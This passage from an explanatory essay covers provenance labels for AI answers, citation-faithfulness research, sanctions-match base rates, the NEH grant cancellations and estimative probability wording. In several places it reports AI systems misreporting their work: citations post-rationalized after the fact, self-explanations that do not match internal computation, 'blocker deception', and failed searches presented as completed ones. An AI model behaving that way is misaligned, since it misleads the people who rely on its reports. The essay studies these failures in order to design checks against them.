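| *Śabda* (testimony) | A cited outside source | The system fetched that source | Retrieved |
| *Abhāva* (absence) | A search that found nothing | The tool returned no results | Inference |
| Ungrounded | No evidence | Nothing, so it flags the claim | Recalled |

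Suppose a user asks the assistant to look for emails from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three and writes a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the number of results, a few extracted facts (such as the sender and subject), the time, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a search that did not happen.

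The model receives the emails, the receipt's identifier, and an instruction to tag each claim in its answer with a class and a receipt. NabaOS looks up each receipt and compares the claim with it. "Alice sent you 3 emails" passes if the receipt records three results. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is tagged as an inference, and NabaOS checks only that emails from Alice exist. The user has to judge whether they show any worry.

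Basu lists the number of results among the fields that the signature protects, but the printed formula for the signature covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore change the count or the extracted facts, which NabaOS compares with the answer, without invalidating the signature. Anyone copying the design should close this gap. A hash also can't be turned back into the text it came from, so a reviewer who wants to see what the emails contained needs the stored text as well.

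To test the system, Basu took correct answers, inserted errors into 1,200 of them and left another 600 unchanged. The cases were in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, with 200 errors of each type. The comparison method in the last column is a small classifier that uses features of the answer, such as the density of its claims, but not receipts.

| Inserted error | NabaOS caught | Classifier caught |
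|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source the system never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. These are good results, but the overall detection rate should be 87 percent, not the 91 percent Basu reports, because the six error types were equally common and their rates average 87 percent. It is also puzzling that NabaOS missed 6 percent of the invented tool calls, because checking whether a receipt exists should catch all of them. Most of the inserted errors were of kinds that a receipt exposes directly, so the detection rate could well be lower on ordinary answers.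 Basu accepts that real errors may be subtler.

Inferences presented as fact were hard to catch because NabaOS relies on the model to tag them. Claude models supplied the tags about 92 percent of the time and open-weight models 85 percent. When the tags were missing, NabaOS treated the whole answer as ungrounded, which is safe but discards a lot of information.

NabaOS also gives each answer a trust level. Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7 percent of the time, and the errors came mainly from tools that returned wrong data. Claims marked "Ungrounded" were correct 71.2 percent of the time. That figure comes from a constructed test, but it fits the earlier advice that a label on a recalled statement should prompt the reader to look for a source without suggesting that the claim is probably false. "Verified" is a risky word for inferences, however, because "Alice is about to resign"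 would pass the premise check if Alice had sent any emails at all.

### Citations that support a claim the model got elsewhere

A receipt shows that a passage reached the model, but readers usually want more from a citation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. According to the article, a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes isn't reliable evidence even of that.

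Language models often cite sources that do not fully support their claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checked seven models on 800 medical questions, producing 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. Doctors who independently assessed the responses reached similar results.

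Newer models do better on the parts of a citation that are easy to see, such as a working link, than on whether the cited page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions, fetched every page they cited and had another model judge how well each page matched the sentence citing it. For the leading companies' models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39 to 77 percent of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its cited claims passed the fact check.

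More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining too many passages. The scoring may also have contributed. The software assumed that a citation covered every uncited sentence before it, so a model that wrote more between citations would lose marks for sentences the citation was never meant to support. I would still be surprised if that explained GPT-5.4's fall of 62 points.

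A citation can pass every such check and still misdescribe how the model reached the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the document was also among those the model received and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model has learned from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the sentence, then searches the supplied documents for one that supports it and cites that. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have written the same sentence without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

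The researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for answering from documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), into a document that did not support the claim, and asked again. They took a citation of the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the phrase went into a random document, 57 percent when it went into a relevant document the model had not cited, and 55 percent when it went into a document the model had cited for something else.

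That last figure is hard to interpret, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show by repeating the test with a control. The control is the same set of documents without the planted words, and the effect of planting is the difference between the two rates:

effect = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

A model that has already cited a document for one sentence will normally cite it again, whether or not anyone plants words in it. In one dataset, the model cited such a document in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them. A high raw citation rate is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization.

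For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, so the raw rate needs no correction. Khan and Bhuyan planted four words at a time and found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. These rates are far below the 57 percent for Command R+, but the two studies tested different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

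Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. This training did not measurably reduce how often the agents moved their citations, and one agent moved them slightly more often on web text. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but not one of two or three.

The planting test is indirect evidence about correct citations, because the altered passage usually doesn't support the claim at all. The test shows a model citing the wrong passage because of a few words in it, and the researchers infer that some correct citations are produced the same way. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable explanation. Since the words are in the altered passage, the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

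A more direct test is to change the fact itself, as Ozturk and Aydiner did in their five cases. A developer could replace "rejected" with "approved" in the Halden minutes and ask the question again. If the system still answers that the committee rejected sanctions, it probably did not rely on that passage. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning by replacing one step with a contradictory one and letting the model continue. However, when a document and the model's training agree, either might be enough to produce the claim, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used both.

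A reader who opens the minutes and finds the sentence there has little reason to care whether the model relied on them. Faithfulness matters more when the reader doesn't check, or when the source is too long and technical to check easily. It also matters when a source changes. If the committee corrects its minutes, a system that answers from training may repeat the old decision and cite the corrected minutes.

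### Asking the model where a claim came from

Since a log can't show what happened inside the model, one alternative is to ask the model where a claim came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested a very simple version of this question in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Psychologists use "reality monitoring" for a person's ability to tell things they perceived from things they imagined. In the adapted task, a model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to label the second word as coming from outside or from itself, and report its confidence.

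The six models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. When the question came straight after the word, they recognized their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48 to 100 percent, and errors occurred mainly because a model had failed to repeat the supplied word correctly.

The results changed when the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they classified 76 percent of the supplied words correctly but only 38 percent of their own. Guessing would give 50 percent. Most models barely distinguished the two and tended to answer "external", with Llama 3.3 70B the main exception. Across the delayed tests, stated confidence did not predict whether an answer was right after Ranjan and colleagues accounted for the model and the conditions.

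Telling the models whether each answer was right evened out the two rates at about 57 percent each, but it didn't make the models reliable. The smallest Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. Llama 3.3 70B got better at identifying sources in the shorter conversations, but its confidence now predicted which of its answers were correct less well than chance.

These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. Ranjan and colleagues also kept the software's default limit on how much conversation a model could process. If that limit was too short for the longer sessions, some early words would have dropped out and the models could only have guessed about them. Either way, it makes little sense to ask a model for information a log already contains. Here the transcript recorded who had supplied every word, so a simple program could have answered each question perfectly.

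Whether a model recalled or inferred a claim is harder to establish, because no transcript contains the answer and the model's own explanation may not match what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. Similarly, a model might write "I concluded this from the later minutes" because an analyst normally would, whether or not it used the minutes.

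The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning is less helpful than it used to be.

### When a search fails and the model fills the gap

Suppose the system tries to open the minutes from after 14 March and the server doesn't respond. The model can report the failure, or it can write "The later minutes contain no new decision", which reads the same as if the system had searched every page. Fabricated evidence can enter an analyst's pipeline in much the same way.

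OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that stops a piece of work. A missing sentence misleads the reader whether or not "deception" is the right word for it.

A developer can instruct the model to report such failures, but the runtime already knows that the server didn't respond and can report it without the model's cooperation. This requires a log that distinguishes between several outcomes:

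- The system never ran the search.
- The search started but failed, for instance because the server timed out.
- The search finished and found nothing.
- The search found something, but the system did not pass it to the model.

The receipt in NabaOS has a field for the number of results but none for whether the search succeeded. If a search fails because of a server error and produces a receipt with zero results, the check for absence will pass and the system will confirm "no new decision." A separate status field would prevent this.

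A completed search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of absence if it could not have found the answer. The later minutes might be scanned images with no searchable text, or the secretary might have spelled the name "Haldan". The record should therefore include the query and the number of files the software could read, so that a reviewer can judge how strong that evidence is.

In Basu's design, the runtime writes one receipt for every call, so software can also list the receipts left out of the answer. Most of these omissions will be harmless, since a system may try several queries before one works. But if a failed search bears on a claim in the answer and no later search replaced it, the software should attach the failure to that claim.

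### What to log, what to estimate and how to label the rest

The evidence suggests the following division of work.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the search run, finish and return anything? | Log it |
| Which text reached the model? | Log it |
| Does the answer repeat a passage word for word? | Compare the characters |
| Does a passage support a paraphrase or an inference? | Estimate it, using a person or another model |
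| Did the model rely on the passage? | Estimate it, by changing the passage and running the question again |
| Did the model remember an unsupported claim or infer it? | No reliable method yet |

Testing every claim to see whether the model relied on the retrieved passage would mean running most questions several times. Testing a sample of answers and publishing the rate of reliance for the whole system is more practical. The label "retrieved" does not mean that the model used the passage, and the interface should avoid phrases such as "based on" that imply it did.

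The model's own tags can still be useful if they can only make a label more cautious. If the log contains a suitable passage but the model tags the claim as its own inference, the software labels it "inference" and keeps the link to the passage. If the model tags a claim "retrieved" and the log contains no such passage, the software ignores the tag. As a result, readers will sometimes check a claim more carefully than they needed to, which seems acceptable.

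A claim labeled "recalled" keeps that label even when the model gives a convincing account of where the claim came from. A failed search needs its own notice beside the claim it affects. For Halden Marine, the notice might read: "Later minutes: 9 of 11 files searched, no new decision found; 2 files did not open." Whether there was a new decision then stays unsettled until somebody opens the other two files.

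## Deciding when a match supports a judgment

With labels and a log, a compliance officer can see that the warning about Halden Marine began as a hit in the minutes of 14 March. The officer still has to decide whether to hold the firm's payment. That depends on the results of further checks and on the base rate, which reduces the reliability of even a good matcher's hits more than most people expect.

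### How often a hit is right

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 customer records, and 100 of those customers really are on a sanctions list. The bank's matcher flags 95 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else:

- True hits: 95% of 100 = 95
- False hits: 2% of 99,900 = 1,998
- Share of hits that are true: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = about 4.5%

So about 21 of every 22 hits identify the wrong person, although nothing has malfunctioned. The matcher is rarely wrong about any one record, but it checks roughly a thousand innocent records for every true match.

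If 10,000 of the customers were on the list, the same matcher would produce 9,500 true hits and 1,800 false ones, so 84 percent of its hits would be true. If only ten were on it, less than half a percent of its hits would be true. An accuracy figure in a sales brochure therefore means little to buyers who don't know how common true cases are in their own files.

The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the search, the odds that a given customer is on the list are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A hit multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the matcher flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones. Here the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5, so the odds become 47.5 to 999, or about 1 to 21. A hit is strong evidence because it raises the odds nearly fiftyfold, but the odds started so low that the customer is still probably not on the list.

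The bank could add a second, independent check, such as comparing birth years, that passes 90 percent of true hits and 5 percent of false ones. That would leave 85.5 true hits and 99.9 false ones, so about 46 percent of the remaining hits would be true. Another independent check of the same quality would raise that to 94 percent. But each check also discards some true cases. Of the original 100, the bank would have lost 14 or 15 after the birth-year check and 23 after the next one.

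Often nobody knows the base rate, but the bank can estimate the share of hits that are true without it by fully investigating a random sample of, say, 200 hits. If nine turn out to be true, then about 4.5 percent of all hits are true. The sample gives no information about the people the matcher missed.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

The rise from 4.5 to 46 percent depends on the two checks being independent. This means that a false record that passed the name matcher is no more likely than any other false record to pass the birth-year check, and that passing the name matcher doesn't change a true record's chance of passing the birth-year check either. This assumption rarely holds exactly, because records reach the second check by resembling a true case. A vendor may have measured the 5 percent on randomly chosen records, which is a much easier test.

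The next table keeps the 90 percent pass rate for true hits and changes only the rate for false ones.

| False hits that pass the second check | False hits left | Share of remaining hits that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 46% |
| 20% | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 999 | 8% |
| 90% | 1,798 | 4.5% |

In the last row, the second check passes true and false hits at the same rate, so it adds no evidence. The bank can still report that every remaining customer has "passed two checks".

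AI systems make it easy to mistake a repeated check for independent confirmation. A developer may ask a second model to confirm a hit, but if it reads the same short passage as the first, it is likely to be misled by the same word. Showing it the first model's answer makes a repeated error more likely. Similarly, two news articles that repeat one press release amount to one source. A human reviewer who sees the word "MATCH" in red before opening the file is probably not independent either.

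The best remedy is a second check that uses different information. Comparing company registration numbers works better than a looser name comparison because it depends little on how the name is spelled. The developer should test the second check on false hits from the first, not on ordinary records. The sample of 200 would supply about 190 false hits.

### From hit to conclusion

Before checking anything, someone has to write down a claim definite enough to be false. "Concerns around Halden Marine" won't do. "This committee has imposed sanctions on Halden Marine, and they are in force today" will. The checks then go roughly as follows:

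1. **Confirm identity.** Compare the registration number, address or owners of the Halden in the minutes with those of the customer. If they belong to different firms, stop.
2. **Read the context.** Read the whole passage, and the document around it if the passage is unclear. Here the reader reaches the word "rejected".
3. **Check use against mention.** A press release may repeat a rival's accusation only to deny it. Models often confuse the two, as Gligorić and colleagues found, so a model's word alone is not enough.
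4. **Weigh the source.** Ask whether its author was in a position to know, and whether it is the original record or somebody's summary.
5. **Look for contrary evidence.** Search for what ought to exist if the claim is false, such as a later decision lifting the sanctions.
6. **Conclude or decline.** State the judgment with its reasons, or state that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

This sequence is a proposal based on the ways hits go wrong, not an official standard. It starts with identity because checking that usually takes little effort, and the other checks are wasted if the document is about somebody else.

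### Matching on names alone

In 2011 a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, told Sergio Ramirez that he couldn't buy a car on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021). The list actually had a name similar to his.

The information came from TransUnion, a company that sells credit reports. TransUnion offered to flag consumers whose names resembled one on a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals kept by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Its software compared only first and last names, as Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021) explains. A credit file usually contains a date of birth and an address, so an independent check would probably have been easy.

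Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185 people who, during a six-month period, had received a letter from TransUnion calling their name a "potential match" for one on the list. According to the Federalist Society, the jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act and over $6,000 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

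The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in June 2021. It held that only a plaintiff "concretely harmed" by a violation of the Act can seek damages from a private defendant in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to third parties, and those members could sue over the false flag (Jones Day, *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions*, 2021). The other 6,332 could not, because the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone outside TransUnion received the flag. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought they had been harmed too, and called TransUnion's conduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*).

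The Court was deciding who may sue, so the case sets no standard for how careful a match must be. But it suggests that a hedge may not make a weak match safe to send. The majority found that all 1,853 people had suffered concrete harm, even though TransUnion had classed them only as potential matches. The dealership told Ramirez that he was on the list, whatever the report said about the match being "potential".

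### The cancelled humanities grants

In the next case, nobody doubted which grants the software had found, so confirming identity would not have helped. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how officials chose them.

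Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the selection. Neither had experience reviewing humanities projects. Fox started by searching short grant descriptions for words including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants". Meanwhile, NEH's own staff had rated how strongly each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects the new administration opposed.

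Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and fit, with its explanation, into fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Some of the resulting explanations were:

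| Project | Why ChatGPT linked it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitizing Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A new pavilion at a whaling museum | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |

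The whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", but it referred to an exhibit for visitors. Reading the application might have clarified what the museum meant. The explanation for the Roman laws is a restatement of the project with the label DEI added, without even a misleading word like "inclusive".

Nobody could calculate an error rate for this process, because Fox never defined DEI and so there was no fact of the matter about which grants qualified. The phrase "relate at all" also set the threshold about as low as possible. The keyword search and ChatGPT had both worked from the same short descriptions, so they were poor checks on each other. The staff ratings were a better check, since the staff knew the programme. The staff had found no connection in these grants, so wherever ChatGPT answered "Yes", the disagreement was a good reason to read the application, but DOGE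 accepted ChatGPT's answer.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received the results in a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written any of it. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so a "No" was apparently not enough to save a grant. He later agreed under oath that some of the explanations he was shown did not make sense. He said that one of them, about digitizing books with movable flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant".

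McMahon found no example of Fox disagreeing with a ChatGPT rationale and keeping the grant. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its "to cancel" lists and spared only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration. According to the opinion, DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them for that reason alone.

In the ruling of 7 May 2026, McMahon found the grant cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because the government had singled out grants for the views it thought they expressed. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. McMahon wrote that many of ChatGPT's classifications were plainly incoherent but that this was not what mattered, so the government would have lost even if every classification had been correct.

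The grantees had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. That argument came closest to testing the process itself, but McMahon did not decide the claims under that Act. The opinion therefore gives builders no legal standard for how much checking a match needs, though it is clear about responsibility. The government had suggested that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so there was no distinction to draw between DOGE and ChatGPT.

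The court ordered NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

### Whether models weigh their sources

A person who reads that Halden Marine is under sanctions will usually care whether the claim comes from a government register or an obscure website. A system that searches the web has to make the same distinction, and there is now good evidence that language models barely do so unless told to.

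*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, July 2026) reports nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. In each trial, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a particular answer and asked what it thought now. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of existing ratings.

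A model that weighs sources sensibly should move further from its original answer when the site is more reliable. The best models scored 0.06 on a rank correlation between reliability and the size of the move, where 1 means the move always increases with reliability and 0 means the two are unrelated. In matched comparisons, models made the larger move for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, but neither mattered much, with average correlations of 0.07 and 0.03.

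Larger and newer models were better at judging the claims themselves. GPT-5 was the best at changing its answer more when the new figure was closer to the truth, and it kept a correct answer 92 percent of the time. But its correlation with source reliability was 0.03, no better than much weaker models. More capable models have appeared since, but this pattern gives no particular reason to expect them to weigh sources better.

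Part of the problem is that the models could rate the sites moderately well but did not use those ratings unprompted. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite ratings. The size of their moves then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but its correlation with the composite ratings rose only to 0.09. The instruction made the models use their own ratings, but those ratings were not accurate enough to help much.

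There are reasons not to read too much into the low scores. The researchers assigned answers to sites at random, so the reliable sites were no more accurate than the others within the test. The models could not have known this, but a model that judged each number on its merits would have lost no accuracy by ignoring the source. The model also kept its original answer in about 48 percent of trials, which limited how much the source could affect the results. Few people would use a news site's general reputation to settle a question about teacher-to-pupil ratios in Angola. However, two smaller models behaved much the same when the researchers presented the claim as a web search result, which answers the objection that the models had only the user's word for what the site said.

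Where possible, builders would do well to have software weigh sources instead of the model. Before the model reads a document, the software can attach a rating, or at least a type such as official register, committee minutes, news report or unknown website. Where no list of ratings or types exists, asking the model to rate the source first takes little extra work and helps a bit. The rating should also fit the claim, since a committee's minutes are authoritative only about its own decisions.

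### Contrary evidence and declining to conclude

Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI". A request like that can only produce evidence for one side. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what the users wanted and supplied reasons to suit them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the prompt alone could explain a good deal, because nearly any humanities project relates to diversity somehow if relating "at all" is enough.

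A better prompt would ask for the strongest evidence on each side and where in the document it occurs. Searches should cover both sides too. If the system looked for "Halden" near "sanctions", it should also look for "Halden" near "rejected", "lifted" and "removed", and check the places where a decision to reject or lift sanctions would appear.

Evidence that fits the claim may fit its opposite nearly as well, as the Halden string hit did. The likelihood ratio of such evidence is close to 1, so a system can collect ten such items and cite them all while adding almost no support for the claim.

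The system also needs a way to leave a case undecided. Fox's prompt allowed "Yes." and "No." but not "The description doesn't settle it", which will often be the right answer for a two-sentence summary of a research project. An undecided output should state what matched and what is missing, for example "Name match only. The registration number is missing from the minutes, so this may be a different Halden." The officer then knows what to ask the customer for. The software should store unresolved cases separately so that nobody later counts them as cleared.

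A system that too often declines to judge a match returns its whole workload to reviewers, who have limited time. A builder can reduce this burden by ranking unresolved hits by how much one more check would change the odds that the match is correct. Hits missing a birth date should go first, because the date is quick to obtain and could rule out most of the false hits.

### When a match is enough

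Sometimes no further check is necessary. If software compares a file's hash with the hash of a known virus, accidental matches are so rare that a match practically proves the files are identical, even when the base rate of viruses is low. Context can still matter, because the file may be in a researcher's collection of viruses.

The more interesting case is a weak match that justifies action anyway. Let *p* be the probability that a hit is true, *L* the loss from leaving a true case alone while somebody checks it, and *W* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting at once is worthwhile if

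*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

At 4.5 percent, *L* has to be about 21 times *W*. That ratio is realistic for a bank that blocks a suspicious card payment and texts the customer about it. For each fraud the bank stops, 21 honest customers spend a minute replying to a text, which most of them would probably accept for the protection. Waiting for a full investigation would let the money go, and reviewing the payment afterwards would not recover it. After the independent second check, *L* only has to be about 1.2 times *W*.

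This argument is right but incomplete. A rule against ever acting on a bare match would be a bad one, but *W* has to include everything that happens to the person affected. Cancelling a grant is only partly reversible, because the government can pay later but can't give back a missed year of research. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the NEH grantees, says her award required a year's leave from her job. Another grantee, Lee Jasperse, lost the fellowship that the grant was to fund. The order reinstating the grants came 13 months after the cancellations.

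People can also exaggerate *L*. Two days before most of the cancellations, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. It is hard to see what the government would have lost by spending a few weeks on the applications. Anyone who wants to skip the checks because time is short should have to say what harm the delay would do.

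If acting quickly is justified, the action should be the mildest one that prevents the loss, and it should lapse unless somebody confirms the match. On this reasoning, a facial recognition match may justify a detective's phone call but not an arrest. The officer with the Halden Marine hit could reasonably hold the payment for an hour, tell the firm that the reason is a name match, and read the minutes of 14 March. If the minutes concern the right Halden and no other evidence has turned up, the officer can end the hold after seeing "rejected" in them.

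## Stating how likely a judgment is and how good its basis is

The reasoned answer about Halden Marine was that the firm is "probably" not under sanctions. "Probably" expresses a likelihood, the probability that a claim is true, but the compliance officer can't tell from it what that probability is based on. A system could write "probably" after reading eleven sets of minutes or only a single page. The officer therefore also needs to know the confidence in the basis, meaning how good the evidence and reasoning behind the likelihood are.

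Two banks that screen customers by name might both estimate that their next hit has a 4.5 percent chance of being true. The first bases its estimate on a random sample of 200 investigated hits, as in the earlier example. The likelihood is low, but the bank can be confident in its basis, because with a sample of that size the share of true hits very probably lies between 2 and 8 percent. The second bank's basis is weaker, because it combines a vendor's accuracy figures with a guess that one customer in a thousand is on the list. If the real figure is one in a hundred, the chance is 32 percent.

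If both banks had to act immediately, they should treat their next hit the same way. The quality of an estimate's basis matters when there is time to learn more. An afternoon's research could easily move the guessed estimate from 4.5 percent to 30 percent, but it would hardly change the estimate based on a sample.

It is less clear that a claim can be both extremely likely and poorly supported. The National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, discussed this in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024. In one invented forecast, Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and the analysts have moderate confidence, which the paper describes as plausible. In the other, Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and the analysts have low confidence, which the paper describes as nonsensical. That seems right, because a likelihood of 97 percent leaves only 3 percent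 for all the ways the claim could be wrong, including bad evidence. The two scales are therefore separate but not independent, and software could reasonably flag any claim that combines a likelihood above 95 or below 5 percent with a weak basis.

### Fixing the meaning of the words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then found that members of the board that approved the wording had agreed to it with different odds in mind, one thinking of 20 to 80 and another of 80 to 20.

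Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this by assigning probabilities to phrases. They started with eleven phrases but soon dropped that scheme, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. Their next chart had five steps, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the author chooses a word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

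The chart did not become official in Kent's time, but ICD 203, the intelligence directive with the standard on separating information from judgments, now contains something similar. ODNI requires analysts to use one of these sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
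| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets. The bands are symmetrical, so a system that calls a claim "likely" should call its opposite "unlikely", and a program can check this.

On this scale, "probably not under sanctions" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that Halden Marine is under sanctions. Few people would understand that from the phrase. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" suggests the reader can forget about it. An officer about to release a payment should see the number.

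Two more of Kent's rules suit AI systems well. He reserved "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds, and he did not allow "serious" or "distinct" before it. He also warned against stacking likelihood expressions. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, "we believe it likely" would mean 56 percent, which no writer intends. Language models often stack hedges, so limiting them to one likelihood expression per claim would remove much ambiguity.

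### Whether readers take the intended meaning

Defining a word in a directive doesn't make readers use the definition. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that appeared alongside Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

A later experiment used the ICD 203 scale itself. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the scale's terms and asked what probabilities they took the terms to mean. Without guidance, 32 percent of the interpretations matched the directive on average. When the range appeared in brackets beside the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", 66 percent did. Putting the same ranges in a pop-up note or a table that readers could click to open made no substantial difference.

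This result strongly supports printing the number next to the word every time, though it is a little discouraging that a third of the interpretations still fell outside the range given in the sentence. The experiment measured understanding but did not test how people make decisions or react to confidence displays in AI products.

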